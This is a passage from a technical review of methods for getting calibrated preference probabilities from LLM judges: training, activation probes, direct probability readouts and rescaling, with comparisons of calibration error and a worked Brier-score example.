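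This training gave the lowest squared error for both models in the earlier table. It also raised agreement with the majority of the Gemini votes to 87.1% for Gemma and 85.8% for Qwen. Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders on 90% of pairs, compared with 64% when the untrained model reasoned and stated its confidence.

The researchers also compared two ways to use 50,000 annotations. Reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each worked better than supervised training on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. They attribute this to the greater variety of prompts, although the training methods also differ.

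The trained judges still made large errors. Their mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28. Some of this comes from noise in the target, which is a share of ten votes, but for a 70/30 pair that noise accounts for only 0.021 of the squared error.

The judge also learns the preferences of whoever supplied the votes, in this case Gemini. But Li and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three people, and Gemma agreed with the human majority on 73% of them, compared with a published 66% for GPT-4. This shows that the training carried over to human choices, but not that the stated probabilities matched how people's votes split.

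### Reading confidence from activations

Training the whole judge may be unnecessary if its activations already contain a usable probability. Radharapu and colleagues let the judge reason, took its activations at the last token, and trained a linear probe on them to predict whether the verdict was right. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights chosen to minimize the Brier score. For preference data, a right verdict matches the human vote, so the probe's output can serve as a soft label.

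These are expected calibration errors for three judges. The researchers trained the probes on data like the human preferences and did not train them on RewardBench:

| Judge and dataset | Stated confidence | Share of 10 rationales | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, human preferences | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| Llama 70B, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 32B, human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
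| Llama 8B, RewardBench | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe was best for both Llama judges on human preferences and needed about a tenth of the computation of sampling ten rationales. On RewardBench it did worst for all three judges. The comparisons there are easier, and the probe assigned too low a probability to verdicts that were usually right.

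A probe with low calibration error may still be unable to tell reliable verdicts from doubtful ones. On JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues found that the probe scored a right verdict higher than a wrong one between 52% and 71% of the time across seven judges, where 50% is chance. Some of these labels would therefore carry little information beyond the judge's average accuracy.

Probes require access to the model's activations and thousands of labeled comparisons. A developer may also have to train a new probe after any change to the judge.

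### A probability without generated text

Agnihotri and Kapoor omit the rationale. They test their own company's judge, a 26-billion-parameter model with an added output layer that turns its final activations into probabilities for a list of options. It can assess in a single pass whether a response is correct. They average over both orders of the options and rescale the result with two parameters fitted on 1,024 labeled answers.

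Training a small model on mathematics with this probability as the reward raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as with the answer key as the reward (76.9%). When the reward came from a judge built on the same base model but read through its ordinary token probabilities, the trained model scored 75.5%. The 1.3-point difference could be chance, but the judges' calibration differed more clearly. The expected calibration error on the trained model's own answers was 0.074 for the new readout and 0.141 for ordinary token probabilities.

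The judge did worse on problems it could not reliably solve. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems the policy usually failed, the average reward was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were right. On code, answers scoring above 0.9 were right 74% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the limits of reading code without running it.

This readout also isn't clearly suited to preferences. On RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, a conventional reward model had lower (better) Brier scores (0.079 and 0.153) than the new judge (0.160 and 0.214). Agnihotri and Kapoor did not compare the new judge with one that reasons first, so their results don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by skipping the rationale.

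Lee and colleagues also tried a reward without a rationale. PaLM 2 Extra Small rated each summary from 1 to 10, and they used the probability-weighted mean rating as the reward. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained this way 60% of the time (56% after correcting for length) over those from a policy trained with a reward model built on the same judge's reasoned labels. The direct reward also avoided using a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes, so the missing rationale may not explain the gain.

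### Why rescaling can't restore what collapse removed

Rescaling is the cheapest correction. A common version, Platt scaling, changes the log-odds of a probability p:

ln(p′ / (1 - p′)) = a ln(p / (1 - p)) + b

A developer chooses a and b to fit a set of labeled comparisons. Temperature scaling is the special case where b is zero. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* uses beta calibration, which has three parameters so that it can treat values near 0 and 1 differently.

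Like clamping, these methods can't separate comparisons that start with the same probability. Suppose a judge gives 0.98 to every response it chooses. On half the pairs 95% of people agree with it, and on the other half 65% do. The best rescaled label is 0.80 for all of them, with a Brier score of 0.160. Labels of 0.95 and 0.65 would lower the score to 0.138, but no formula can turn 0.98 into both.

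*Calibrate, Don't Curate* proves the general result that the lowest possible Brier score is the variance that remains in people's choices once the judge's signal is known. Adding a new signal, such as another judge's vote, can lower this limit, but rescaling an existing one cannot.

Collapsed probabilities often differ slightly, and rescaling can widen the gap. With a = 0.2 and b = 0, values of 0.999 and 0.99999 become 0.80 and 0.91. The wider gap is useful only if more people agree when the original value is larger. Rescaling with a positive a never changes the order of the values. In Radharapu and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, temperature-scaled probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones at rates of 42% to 64%, mostly close to chance.

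Rescaling works much better when the probabilities still have some spread. It reduced the squared error of Li and colleagues' verdict-token probabilities by about a quarter for Gemma and a third for Qwen. Li and colleagues do not mention the judge writing a rationale in this baseline, so these were probably direct verdicts.

The labeled comparisons must also resemble those the judge will see later. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two parameters on mathematics and applied them to four other subjects. On all four, this improved the calibration of their own readout but worsened that of the ordinary token probabilities, whose calibration error on instruction following rose from 0.20 to 0.30.

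### One close comparison, method by method

In the earlier example, people split 70/30 in favor of summary A. The judge's rationales also favor A 70% of the time, whichever summary comes first, and each ends with a probability for A of either 0.98 or 0.02. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.62 when it answers without reasoning, and its reasoned verdicts match people's choices on 78% of all pairs.

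| Method | Label for A | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled rationale | 0.98 or 0.02 | 0.404 |
| One rationale in each order | 0.98, 0.50 or 0.02 | 0.307 |
| 16 rationales | 0.68 if 11 favor A | 0.222 |
| Calibrated counts (7 for A, 2 for B, 3 ties) | 0.68 or 0.51, depending on the parameters | 0.210 or 0.245 for these votes |
| Reasoning only when unsure | 0.98 or 0.02, since 0.62 is below 0.993 | 0.404 |
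| Trained to state a probability | 0.70 if the training succeeds | 0.210 |
| Probe that can't recognize close pairs | 0.78 or 0.22 | 0.284 |
| Direct probability | 0.62 | 0.216 |
| One rationale, rescaled | 0.78 or 0.22 | 0.284 |

The direct probability does well here because the example sets it close to 0.70. When only reasoning would reveal an error, the direct probability can favor the wrong summary, and rescaling would not correct the preference.

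Rescaling can also give a clear preference the same label as a close one. If 95% of people preferred A and every rationale favored A, using 16 rationales would give A a probability of 0.98. The rescaled label would be 0.78, the same as for the close pair whenever its one rationale happened to favor A.
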